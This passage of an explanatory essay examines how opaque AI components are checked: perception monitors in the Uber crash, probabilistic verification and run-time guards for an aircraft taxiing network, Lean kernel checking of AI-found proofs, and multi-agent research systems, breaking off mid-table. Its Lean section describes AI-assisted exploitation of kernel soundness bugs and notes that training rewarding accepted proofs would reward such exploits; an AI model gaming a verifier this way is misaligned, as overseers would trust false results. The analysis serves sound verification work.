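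The threat rule would also have had trouble with the real outputs because it requires a moving object, and Uber's planner treated Herzberg as stationary after most of the label changes. When the lidar first detected her, the system couldn't determine her speed. A synthesizer that relied on these outputs could have concluded that there was no threat. It would have needed its own record of her positions, information that Uber's planner stopped using.

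A monitor could still have noticed the changing labels and made the car slow down as a precaution. Whether that is practical depends on how often labels change when there is no danger, because Uber had suppressed braking to avoid false alarms. Gilpin's paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

Gilpin's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), develops the design further. The synthesizer produces a tree of arguments, and people can ask what supports its conclusion or what would have changed it. Gilpin also tested the design on existing data into which she had inserted mistakes. This test complements the simulated crash because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong.

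### What an unfaithful reason is worth

The reasons in Gilpin's simulation come from the monitors, which receive a subsystem's output but not the calculation behind it. The lidar monitor's reason was that "an object moving of this size is a large moving object", which does little more than restate the output. Such a monitor checks the perception system more than it explains it. Its verdict can be useful as long as its rules are sound, even if its reason has nothing to do with how the subsystem works.

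But this kind of check can miss consistent errors. If the lidar had steadily reported a vehicle in the left lane, the label would have seemed reasonable. A monitor that also tracked Herzberg's movement could have flagged the label, because vehicles don't travel sideways across a road at walking pace.

The synthesizer gave a sensible but wrong reason for its advice. It recommended veering and slowing down because the car was travelling too fast to stop suddenly. Gilpin set the scenario about 6 seconds before impact. In Tempe, the car was about 350 feet from Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in less than half that distance. An engineer who accepted the synthesizer's reason would have blamed the car's speed instead of the forecast, which was the real problem.

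Faithfulness matters more when a higher-level synthesizer uses subsystems' explanations of their own outputs to settle conflicts between them. A vision system might give two wheels and a rider as the reasons for the label "bicycle" when it had actually responded to a reflection. The synthesizer could then favor the wrong subsystem because its explanation seemed more plausible.

False reasons also make faults harder to find afterwards. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a car that drives through a red light. If the explanation correctly says that the car should have stopped, engineers can look for a fault in its perception. If it wrongly says that the light turned green, it hides the fault, which the paper considers the worst case.

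Gilpin wants people to be able to correct machine explanations, and suggests adding layers for annotations and for confidence in each explanation. Correcting one would still require evidence that the reason it gave was false. In Tempe, Herzberg's successive positions could have provided that evidence while the car still had room to stop, without any account of how the perception system chose its labels.

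## An aircraft taxiing system verified around its camera network

Uber's planner accepted every label from the perception system. Engineers can instead measure in advance how often a network's outputs are wrong, then calculate how often those errors would lead to an accident. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses each photograph to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to the centreline. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer.

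The controller is the explainable outer system because anyone can read its rules. The opaque subsystem is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that passes the controller two numbers. The analysis uses TaxiNet's error rates to calculate the chance that the aircraft breaks one of two safety limits, but it doesn't explain why the network gives a particular estimate. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline to remain on the taxiway, and it must not turn more than 35 degrees away from the line.

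### Turning photographs into error rates

TaxiNet's estimates can take any value, so the researchers first grouped them. They divided the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide (centre, near left, near right, far left and far right), and the aircraft's heading into three ranges: straight (within about 12 degrees of the centreline), left and right. An aircraft on the taxiway is therefore in one of 15 states.

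They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 photographs with known positions and counted how often it reported each state as another in a table called a *confusion matrix*. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each report. For example, TaxiNet reported "left" for 2,139 of the 7,035 photographs in which the aircraft pointed straight, or 30.4%.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
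|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, TaxiNet got the heading right 70% of the time and the position band right 62% of the time. The grouping makes it look less accurate than it is, because even a small error can count as a wrong answer, such as placing an aircraft 1.7 metres off the line when it is 1.5 metres off. The average error was about 1.2 metres in position and 8 degrees in heading. However, TaxiNet reported "centre" for 24% of the far-right photographs and 38% of the far-left ones, and each of these errors was at least 3.2 metres.

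### The shortest way off the taxiway

The controller can command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. It commands a right turn if TaxiNet estimates that the aircraft is centred but pointing left, or that it is left of centre and not pointing right. The rules for turning left mirror these. A simple model of the aircraft then computes the next state, and the cycle repeats.

For an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight, the correct command is to go straight. TaxiNet reports "centre" for 84.2% of centred aircraft and "left of centre" for 1.0%. The chance of a mistaken right turn is therefore

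0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 26.6%

Two more mistakes take the aircraft off the taxiway.

| Move | True state | Mistaken command | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centre, pointing straight | Turn right | 26.6% |
| 2 | Near right, pointing right | Go straight | 19.9% |
| 3 | Far right, pointing right | Go straight | 17.2% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway on the right within three moves. The chance of leaving on the left by the matching route is only about 0.006%. TaxiNet often mistakes a straight heading for a left one, so the controller turns right when it shouldn't. TaxiNet then recognises only half of the resulting right headings. Each weakness would be less dangerous alone, and neither is visible in the overall accuracy figures. Păsăreanu and colleagues noticed that the network did better with left headings and thought the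 camera's position might be the reason.

A *model checker* is a program that adds up the probabilities of all the routes to a given outcome, including long ones in which the aircraft recovers and strays again. PRISM, the model checker used here, took less than a tenth of a second for a run of about 30 moves. The calculation takes no longer for a larger network, because it uses only the network's error rates.

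The 0.9% figure is not a forecast for a real aircraft. In the model, one wrong turn is enough to carry the aircraft from the centre into the next band. For simplicity, the model also treats errors in position and heading as independent.

### Occasional errors and lasting glare

Suppose a better network gives a wrong reading 4% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong reading in ten is then 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%. But a single error rarely causes an accident, because the next correct reading lets the controller steer back. If the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three wrong readings in a row, the chance of that happening within ten readings is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

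Now suppose the errors come from glare when the sun is low. Glare makes all ten readings wrong on one taxi run in 25, and every reading is correct on the other 24. The test data would again show an error rate of 4%.

| | Independent errors | Glare on one run in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 4% | 4% |
| Runs with at least one error | 34% | 4% |
| Runs that leave the taxiway | 0.05% | 4% |

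Far fewer runs contain an error, but about 80 times as many end off the taxiway. A confusion matrix can't distinguish the two cases, because it counts the photographs the network misread without recording whether they came from the same run. The model of the taxiing system assumes the case in the left-hand column, drawing a fresh error at every step with a probability that depends only on the aircraft's true state.

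### How certain the error rates are

The rates are estimated from a limited number of photographs. TaxiNet recognised 1,017 of 1,972 right headings, or 51.6%, but the true rate could easily be two percentage points higher or lower. The researchers used the program FACT to turn the uncertainty about all the rates into a range for the final probability, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%.

The calculation was so slow that, within a two-hour limit, FACT could analyze runs of at most three moves, the minimum needed to leave the taxiway. The intervals therefore cover only the start of a taxi run.

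To get even that far, the researchers left out every error the network never made on the photographs, such as reporting a far-left aircraft as right of centre. The network made no such error on the 398 far-left photographs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. The researchers could measure the effect of leaving out the unseen errors in only one case, where it made very little difference. But that case concerned the heading limit over two moves, too few for the aircraft to leave the taxiway.

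### A guard that rejects doubtful images

A *run-time guard* checks a subsystem while it operates and rejects outputs that are likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues built one from rules about the values of TaxiNet's neurons. One rule sets eight conditions on the values of seven neurons. Of 5,554 test photographs, 755 met all eight conditions, and TaxiNet's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees for all of them. People can read such a rule, but they can't learn from it what was wrong with the photograph. The guard also needs access to the network's internals, so a buyer couldn't build one for a model whose internals are secret.

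The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 photographs, or 17.9%. TaxiNet had reported the correct heading for 42% of these, compared with 76% of the rest. With the guard's error rates, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves falls from 0.9% to 0.4%. The researchers' own results also have lower error probabilities and narrower intervals when the guard is on.

After a rejection, the system takes another photograph, and after ten rejections in a row it stops and goes into a safe mode. The researchers put the chance of this at around one in a million. That figure also depends on the rejections being independent, but a second photograph taken moments later in the same glare would probably be rejected too. If glare that the guard recognises lasted throughout one taxi run in 1,000, the system would stop at least that often, which would be inconvenient but safe. Glare that the guard failed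 to recognise would be more dangerous, because the controller would steer using wrong readings.

### Proving the controller safe on a condition

The study is an example of *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Engineers prove that the outer system is safe provided that the subsystem keeps a stated promise, then look for separate evidence that it keeps it. Let *M*₁ be the controller and the aircraft, *M*₂ the camera and the network, *P* the safety requirement and *A* the promise. The rule is

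if *M*₁ satisfies *P* whenever *A* holds, and *M*₂ always satisfies *A*, then *M*₁ and *M*₂ together satisfy *P*

The taxiing study's assumption about the camera network is a set of error rates, and its conclusion is a probability. In a companion paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and two colleagues looked for an assumption that would rule out accidents altogether. They first confirmed that the controller was safe with perfect readings. A program then worked backwards from accidents to find the weakest such assumption, which excludes only readings that could lead to an accident.

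This version of the model has three positions and three headings, so TaxiNet can give nine readings. If the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the promise allows three of them: the correct reading, plus "right of centre, pointing straight" and "centred, pointing right", all of which make the controller turn left. If the aircraft is right of centre but pointing straight, six of the nine are acceptable. The promise therefore allows many wrong readings and is strict only where an error could cause an accident. Boeing has used such conditions to help write requirements for the network.

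The proof covers only the first half of the rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network always satisfies the assumption made about it, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather exactly. Engineers can test the assumption on labelled photographs, or a monitor can check for violations while the aircraft taxis.

A monitor can't check this promise directly, because that requires knowing the aircraft's true position, which the system doesn't know. The researchers therefore derived a stricter promise that refers only to the sequence of readings. This works because each command in their model has exactly one result, so the starting position and the readings together determine where the aircraft must be, though a real aircraft might drift in a crosswind. The researchers used PRISM to confirm that, in the model, an aircraft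 with the monitor never broke either limit. But for both versions of TaxiNet they tried, the chance that the network would violate the promise approached 100% as the run got longer, so the monitor would almost certainly have to intervene eventually.

A contract usually combines a condition with a guarantee, as in "in daylight, the position is correct to within a metre". *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems of this kind, counts a run as satisfying the contract if the condition fails or the guarantee holds. This is standard logic, but it can make the result look better than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 runs take place at night, and the network's position estimate is correct to within a metre in 45 of the 50 daytime runs. The contract holds in 95% of all runs, although the estimate was off by more than a metre in one daytime run out of ten.

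The guarantee must also cover the meaning of the network's output, as well as its format. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a correctly formatted output can still be wrong and invalidate all the reasoning that follows, as when a network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa.

### Bright light, poor light and new airports

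In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet photographs into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet recognised 91.25% of headings in the bright photographs and 53.87% in the dark ones. The researchers built a separate confusion matrix for each set and calculated the chance of breaking either safety limit within 40 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining probability.

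| Light in the first 20 steps | Light in the next 20 steps | Chance of breaking a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random | Mixed at random | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single matrix for all the photographs, as the 2023 study did, which is equivalent to choosing the lighting at random again at every step. Its figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues advise treating such high probabilities with caution because the models are so simple. The comparison between bright and dark days is more informative than any single figure.

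They also bound the risk of an accident in runs of any length, even when the order of light and dark is unknown. Suppose that, from any permitted starting condition, the chance of an accident in a 20-step stretch is at most ε, and that an aircraft that avoids one always ends the stretch in a permitted condition. The chance of an accident in *k* stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. For bright light, they proved that both conditions hold with ε = 1%, which gives at most 9.6% over ten stretches. If light and dark can alternate in any order, ε rises to 30.6% and the bound reaches 84% after only five stretches, which is too high to be useful. Like the 34% figure, these bounds assume that errors are independent, because the researchers calculated ε from a model that draws a new error at every step, using the rates for the current light and the aircraft's true state. Glare that lasted a whole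 stretch could therefore push the risk above the bound.

This approach requires someone to think of darkness in advance and photograph it. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) consider a system that moves to a new environment. They prove safety for a range of error rates, then use data from the new environment to estimate the chance that the error rates there fall within that range. Suppose a proof covers error rates from 3% to 6%, and the network misreads 18 of 200 photographs (9%) at a new airport. If engineers know nothing else about the airport, there is less than a 5% chance that the true rate is within the range. The proof is still valid, but they have little reason to think it applies there. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill,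 so its value for aircraft is still unknown.

Error rates can also guide decisions during a run. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, propose a *shield*, which blocks commands that may be unsafe given everything the network has reported so far. The numbers in their worked example can describe an aircraft that is either left or right of the line. The shield starts with a chance of 40% to 60% that the aircraft is on the left, and the network reports "left". According to the test data, it does so for 70% to 90% of aircraft on the left and 20% to 40% of those on the right. In the worst case, the chance that the aircraft really is on the left is

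0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

It is 87% in the best case. If a right turn is safe only from the left side, a shield that requires 60% certainty blocks the turn.

The guarantee holds even if the error rates change from one reading to the next, as long as they stay within the measured ranges, which they wouldn't if glare spoiled every reading. It also holds if a new controller brings the aircraft into different positions, because the shield uses a separate error rate for each position. Scarbro and Mangal report that their method made four simulated systems, including TaxiNet, safer than existing shields did, but the version with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

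An attacker who alters the camera's input can choose the worst error at the worst moment, so error rates from ordinary photographs don't apply. In a simulation in *GUARDIAN* (2026), small changes calculated by an attacker could make a taxiing aircraft break its safety limits unless a filter corrected its commands. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) trains a model to replace the camera rather than the network, so any conclusion depends on how closely that model resembles the real scene.

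### What aviation authorities ask for

Păsăreanu and colleagues hoped that their method would supply some of the numbers regulators will need to certify AI in aircraft. Regulators are still preparing the rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. An aircraft that taxied without supervision would apparently fall outside the first proposal.

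Industry is writing its own standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

In a paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the conditions its developers intend it for. The evidence includes robustness tests, monitoring of performance in use, and controls on how developers collect, select and label data. Developers also have to show that the data are representative.

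Boeing could declare that the taxiing system is only for use in bright light. The relevant figure from Watson and colleagues would then be 3.0% instead of 30.7%. That is still far too high for an aircraft, although the crude model may account for part of it. The aircraft would also need a separate way to detect when the light is too poor, because an estimate of position and heading doesn't show how dark the photograph was.

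## Mathematical proofs found by an opaque model and checked by a small program

If an opaque program outputs 8051 = 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, without knowing how the program found it. The program may have used the fact that 8051 is 90² − 7², tried every divisor in turn, or guessed. Even a program that was wrong 999 times in 1,000 would be usable here, because multiplication exposes every wrong answer and a wrong answer wastes only time.

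Suppose the program also outputs the claim that 8053 is prime, meaning that it has no factors except 1 and itself. There are no smaller factors to multiply as a check. Dividing 8053 by every prime up to 89 would check the claim, but the same method would take longer than the age of the universe on a 300-digit prime. The program therefore has to supply a *certificate*, extra information that makes its claim easy to check. For 8053, the number 2 and the factorization 8052 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 × 61 are enough. A theorem in number theory guarantees that *n* is prime if there is a number *a* such that *a* to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, and *a* to the power (*n* − 1)/*q* leaves a remainder other than 1 for every prime *q* that divides *n* − 1.

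| Power of 2 | Remainder after division by 8053 |
|---|---|
| 8052 | 1 |
| 8052 ÷ 2 = 4026 | 8052 |
| 8052 ÷ 3 = 2684 | 3497 |
| 8052 ÷ 11 = 732 | 2180 |
| 8052 ÷ 61 = 132 | 6694 |

A computer can calculate each remainder with at most 24 multiplications. The remainders prove that 8053 is prime, and again nobody needs to know how the program found this out.

Not knowing how a program found its answer does no harm if the check rejects every wrong answer and the claim it verifies is the one people need. The second condition is easy to overlook. For example, 8052 = 12 × 671 passes a multiplication check, but it is useless to someone who wanted prime factors.

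### How Lean checks a proof

Proof assistants apply the same idea to mathematics in general. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended.

A Lean proof starts from a formal statement, for example

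∃ a b : ℕ, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051

which means that two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8051. The *proof term* is an object that has to fit this statement exactly. A statement that something exists needs a term containing the thing itself and evidence that it has the right properties, so this term contains 83, 97, evidence that both exceed 1, and evidence that their product is 8051. A statement about every whole number needs a function that takes any number and returns a proof for that number. The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, checks whether the term fits. If the term contained 96 instead of 97, the kernel would compute 7968 and reject it.

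People usually write proofs as *tactics*, commands such as "simplify both sides", which Lean turns into a proof term. A tactic can be complicated or faulty, and an AI model may have chosen it for reasons nobody can follow, but the kernel still checks the finished term. The kernel is the outer system, the AI model is the opaque subsystem, and the Lean file is the handover.

### How AlphaProof finds one

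AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learns from Lean's feedback on its proof attempts. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. A neural network proposes tactics for the current goal and estimates how much work remains in the proof. Lean runs a tactic and returns either an error or a new set of goals. A search program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, uses these estimates to decide which attempts to continue.

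Suppose the goal is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The induction tactic replaces this with two goals, the claim for *n* = 0 and the step from *n* to *n* + 1. The step requires proving *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)², which an algebra tactic does immediately. Other first tactics might not lead to a proof. The search needs only one that does, but it has to prove every goal that tactic creates.

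A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements to give AlphaProof enough practice. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and its network trained on the successful attempts. A bad translation mattered little at this stage, since proving the wrong statement was still good practice. For the hardest problems, the system also generated millions of variants of the problem and trained on those before it solved the original.

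At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was good enough for a silver medal. The comparison with contestants is slightly generous because they have nine hours in all, whereas AlphaProof took up to three days and people had translated the problems into Lean for it.

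### The October 2026 manuscripts

Later systems moved from contest problems to research. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its model had written a Lean proof for every result. The next release, on 6 October, was far larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the release contained the resulting 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results.

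About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

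The first errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's later article credits outside experts with noticing the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it.

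Mathematicians are still working through the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The most important result so far, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed), has fared well. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists have analyzed the proof and found that it combines well-known ideas in a surprising way.

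In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several without one had failed. He treats this as a reason for confidence. This short record is weak evidence on its own, because the three October withdrawals go back to a single sign error. With 58% of the main results unformalized, one error would more likely than not have fallen among them even if Lean made no difference. How the kernel works is a better reason to trust the formalized results.

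Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The failures hardly matter for results with a Lean proof, since the kernel would reject a false proof however many attempts came before it. They matter a good deal for results without one, because reviewers have to find false proofs by reading. If the model failed on 3,600 problems but wrote a convincing false proof for 2% of them, reviewers would have 72 false results to find.

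### What the kernel does not check

The kernel establishes that a proof term fits a formal statement. That leaves four ways for a false or worthless result to get through.

| Fault | What the kernel could accept |
|---|---|
| The statement is too weak | "Some even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" (4 = 2 + 2), when the conjecture is about every even number |
| A definition is wrong | "Some prime is a perfect square", if the definition counts 1 as a prime |
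| The file adds an axiom | Any theorem that the file has first assumed |
| The kernel has a bug | A proof that 0 = 1 |

To deal with the first two faults, people only have to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, and check that these mean what they think they mean. Definitions that appear only inside the proof can be very strange, because the kernel checks everything built on them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved half of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists checked that the formal statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

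Added axioms are even easier to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether the proof uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A reader who skips the list could mistake an unproved theorem for a proved one.

Bugs in the kernel are rare, but they do occur. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no "sorry", but it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days after Kumar published his proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction,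 from which any theorem follows. The developers pushed a fix within about an hour of his report.

The usual protection is to check the proof with several kernels that different people wrote in different languages. One of these, nanoda, did not have the July bug. But according to the release notes for Lean (2026), Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Separate programs seldom share a bug by accident, so a second kernel protects well against honest mistakes, but less well against someone looking for a proof that exploits flaws in both. An AI model could do this without anyone intending it, since training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward a successful exploit. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws, although he sees no sign that one has.

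The largest test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with Claude, the company's model. A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

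Other checks covered the remaining faults. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 modules and examined the axioms behind the theorems. Two comparison tools confirmed that the five main theorems matched the intended statements, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Few results will be checked this thoroughly, and a routine lemma in one of the 722 manuscripts may get only one run of Lean and a quick look at its statement.

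### How often translated statements are wrong

Checking the statement matters most when a model has translated it into Lean, because translation is much less reliable than the kernel's proof checking. Hubert and colleagues tested their translator on 50 representative olympiad problems. It translated 60% correctly on the first attempt. Its success rate was 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics, where problems often describe games or arrangements in words.

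Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The familiar identity (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is therefore not always true, because (3 − 5) + 5 is 5. *ReForm* (2025), a study of automatic translation, reports that human experts had also introduced errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of the Lean statements in existing collections.

Translation errors can also make a whole chain less accurate than the figures for its separate steps suggest. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) examined a standard set of contest problems in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. The best published accuracy was 97% for translating problems and 69% for proving them, which would give about 67% for both steps if the failures were independent. The researchers found that the two steps together produced a proof of the original problem in only about 36% of cases. In more than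 half of the set, the Lean statement didn't match the problem in words. After they corrected the set, the best result rose to 70%.

A translation error that turns a true claim into a false one makes the prover fail, which may lead someone to investigate, but an error that makes the claim too easy lets the prover succeed, so nobody has a reason to look. Suppose that of 100 translated statements, 80 are correct, 10 are false and 10 are trivially easy. A prover that solves 30% of the correct ones and all of the easy ones produces 34 accepted proofs. Ten of these, or 29%, prove the wrong thing, although only 20% of the statements were wrong.

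OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, has a related fault. OpenAI published it in September 2026 as a paper with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that for one estimate, the Lean code proves a weaker statement than the paper does. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI allows that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The result is therefore probably correct. But the paper does not faithfully explain the Lean proof, so a mathematician who reads it to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no kernel has checked.

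### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Alpöge published no paper proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His attempts to get readable text from Claude came to more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to share. Reading the Lean code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. The code as a whole is opaque, even though none of it is secret and every step follows fixed rules. A proof may depend on all of its lines, whereas one short rule in a rule book may settle a case.

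For some purposes, it doesn't matter that people can't follow the proof. Number theorists have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", which depend only on the hypothesis being true. A cryptographer who relies on one of these results wouldn't need to follow a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis.

Mathematicians usually want more than a proof that passes the checker. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, distinguishes establishing a theorem from explaining why it is true, and thinks people will have to isolate the essential ideas in the code. The reasons are partly practical. Someone who knows which step of a proof fails for a similar function knows where to start on the next problem, but the kernel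 only outputs "yes", whether the argument is deep or tedious.

Opinions on the October manuscripts also depended on whether people could learn from them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics. These views are compatible because an important result can have a useless write-up.

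It isn't clear yet how often an explanation will follow. For the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, experts had one within two weeks. Alpöge expects the full proof to become much simpler, probably soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the draft is correct, it could give the reasons that the Lean code doesn't show, though for a different proof.

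### Tasks that have no kernel

Mathematics suits this arrangement because a short formal statement can capture everything people want to be sure of. In most everyday tasks, a person or program can immediately check only some parts.

| Task | Easy to check | No complete check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a wedding | Cost, number of seats | Whether the guests enjoy it |
| Fill in a tax return | The sums | Whether the receipts are genuine |
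| Summarise a long report | Whether the quotations appear in it | Whether it omits something important |
| Write a program | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Score a loan applicant | Whether the file is hers | Whether she will repay |
| Spot a pedestrian in a photograph | Whether the label is a valid one | Whether the label is right, short of a person looking |

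People can measure how often the scoring model and the camera give wrong outputs, as engineers did for the taxiing aircraft, but they can't certify each output.

Designers can sometimes move part of a task into the middle column by asking for a certificate along with the answer. For example, a model that summarises a report can give a page number for every claim, so a reader can check each one in a minute or two. Omissions are harder to check because the summary gives no page numbers for what it left out. To find them, the reader would have to go through the whole report, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

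## Language-model agents that hand work to other agents

Page references make a summary easier to check, but few people will follow every reference in a report that draws on dozens of web pages. Teams of *agents* now write such reports. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a search engine, until it has finished a task. It can also hand part of the task to another agent. The handover is ordinary text, which may contain reasons as well as results.

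### A lead agent and its subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a service of this kind. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, usually three to five, which search at the same time. Each subagent gets a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. It reads what it finds, refines its searches and sends the lead agent a summary of its findings. The lead agent then either orders more research or writes the report. Finally, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to passages in the source documents.

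The lead agent is the outer system, and the subagents are its opaque subsystems. People can read the lead agent's plan, its instructions to the subagents and its report, but they can't follow how it arrived at them, because it is a language model too. They can't redo its judgment that one finding mattered more than another, as they could redo the sum in the lender's points table.

The subagents condense what they read for the lead agent. Each has its own *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the lead agent never has to read all the pages, but it also doesn't see whatever the subagents leave out. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Much of that advantage probably comes from the volume of reading. Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as much text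 as a chat does, and on a separate test of web browsing, the amount of text used explained 80% of the differences in performance.

### How 9% becomes 30%

Suppose a town asks such a system whether to replace its schools' boilers with heat pumps. The schools spend $2 million a year on heating, and a loan for the heat pumps would cost $400,000 a year. A subagent finds a page about a trial in 12 schools, where savings averaged 9% and reached 30% in one school.

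| Step | Agent | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
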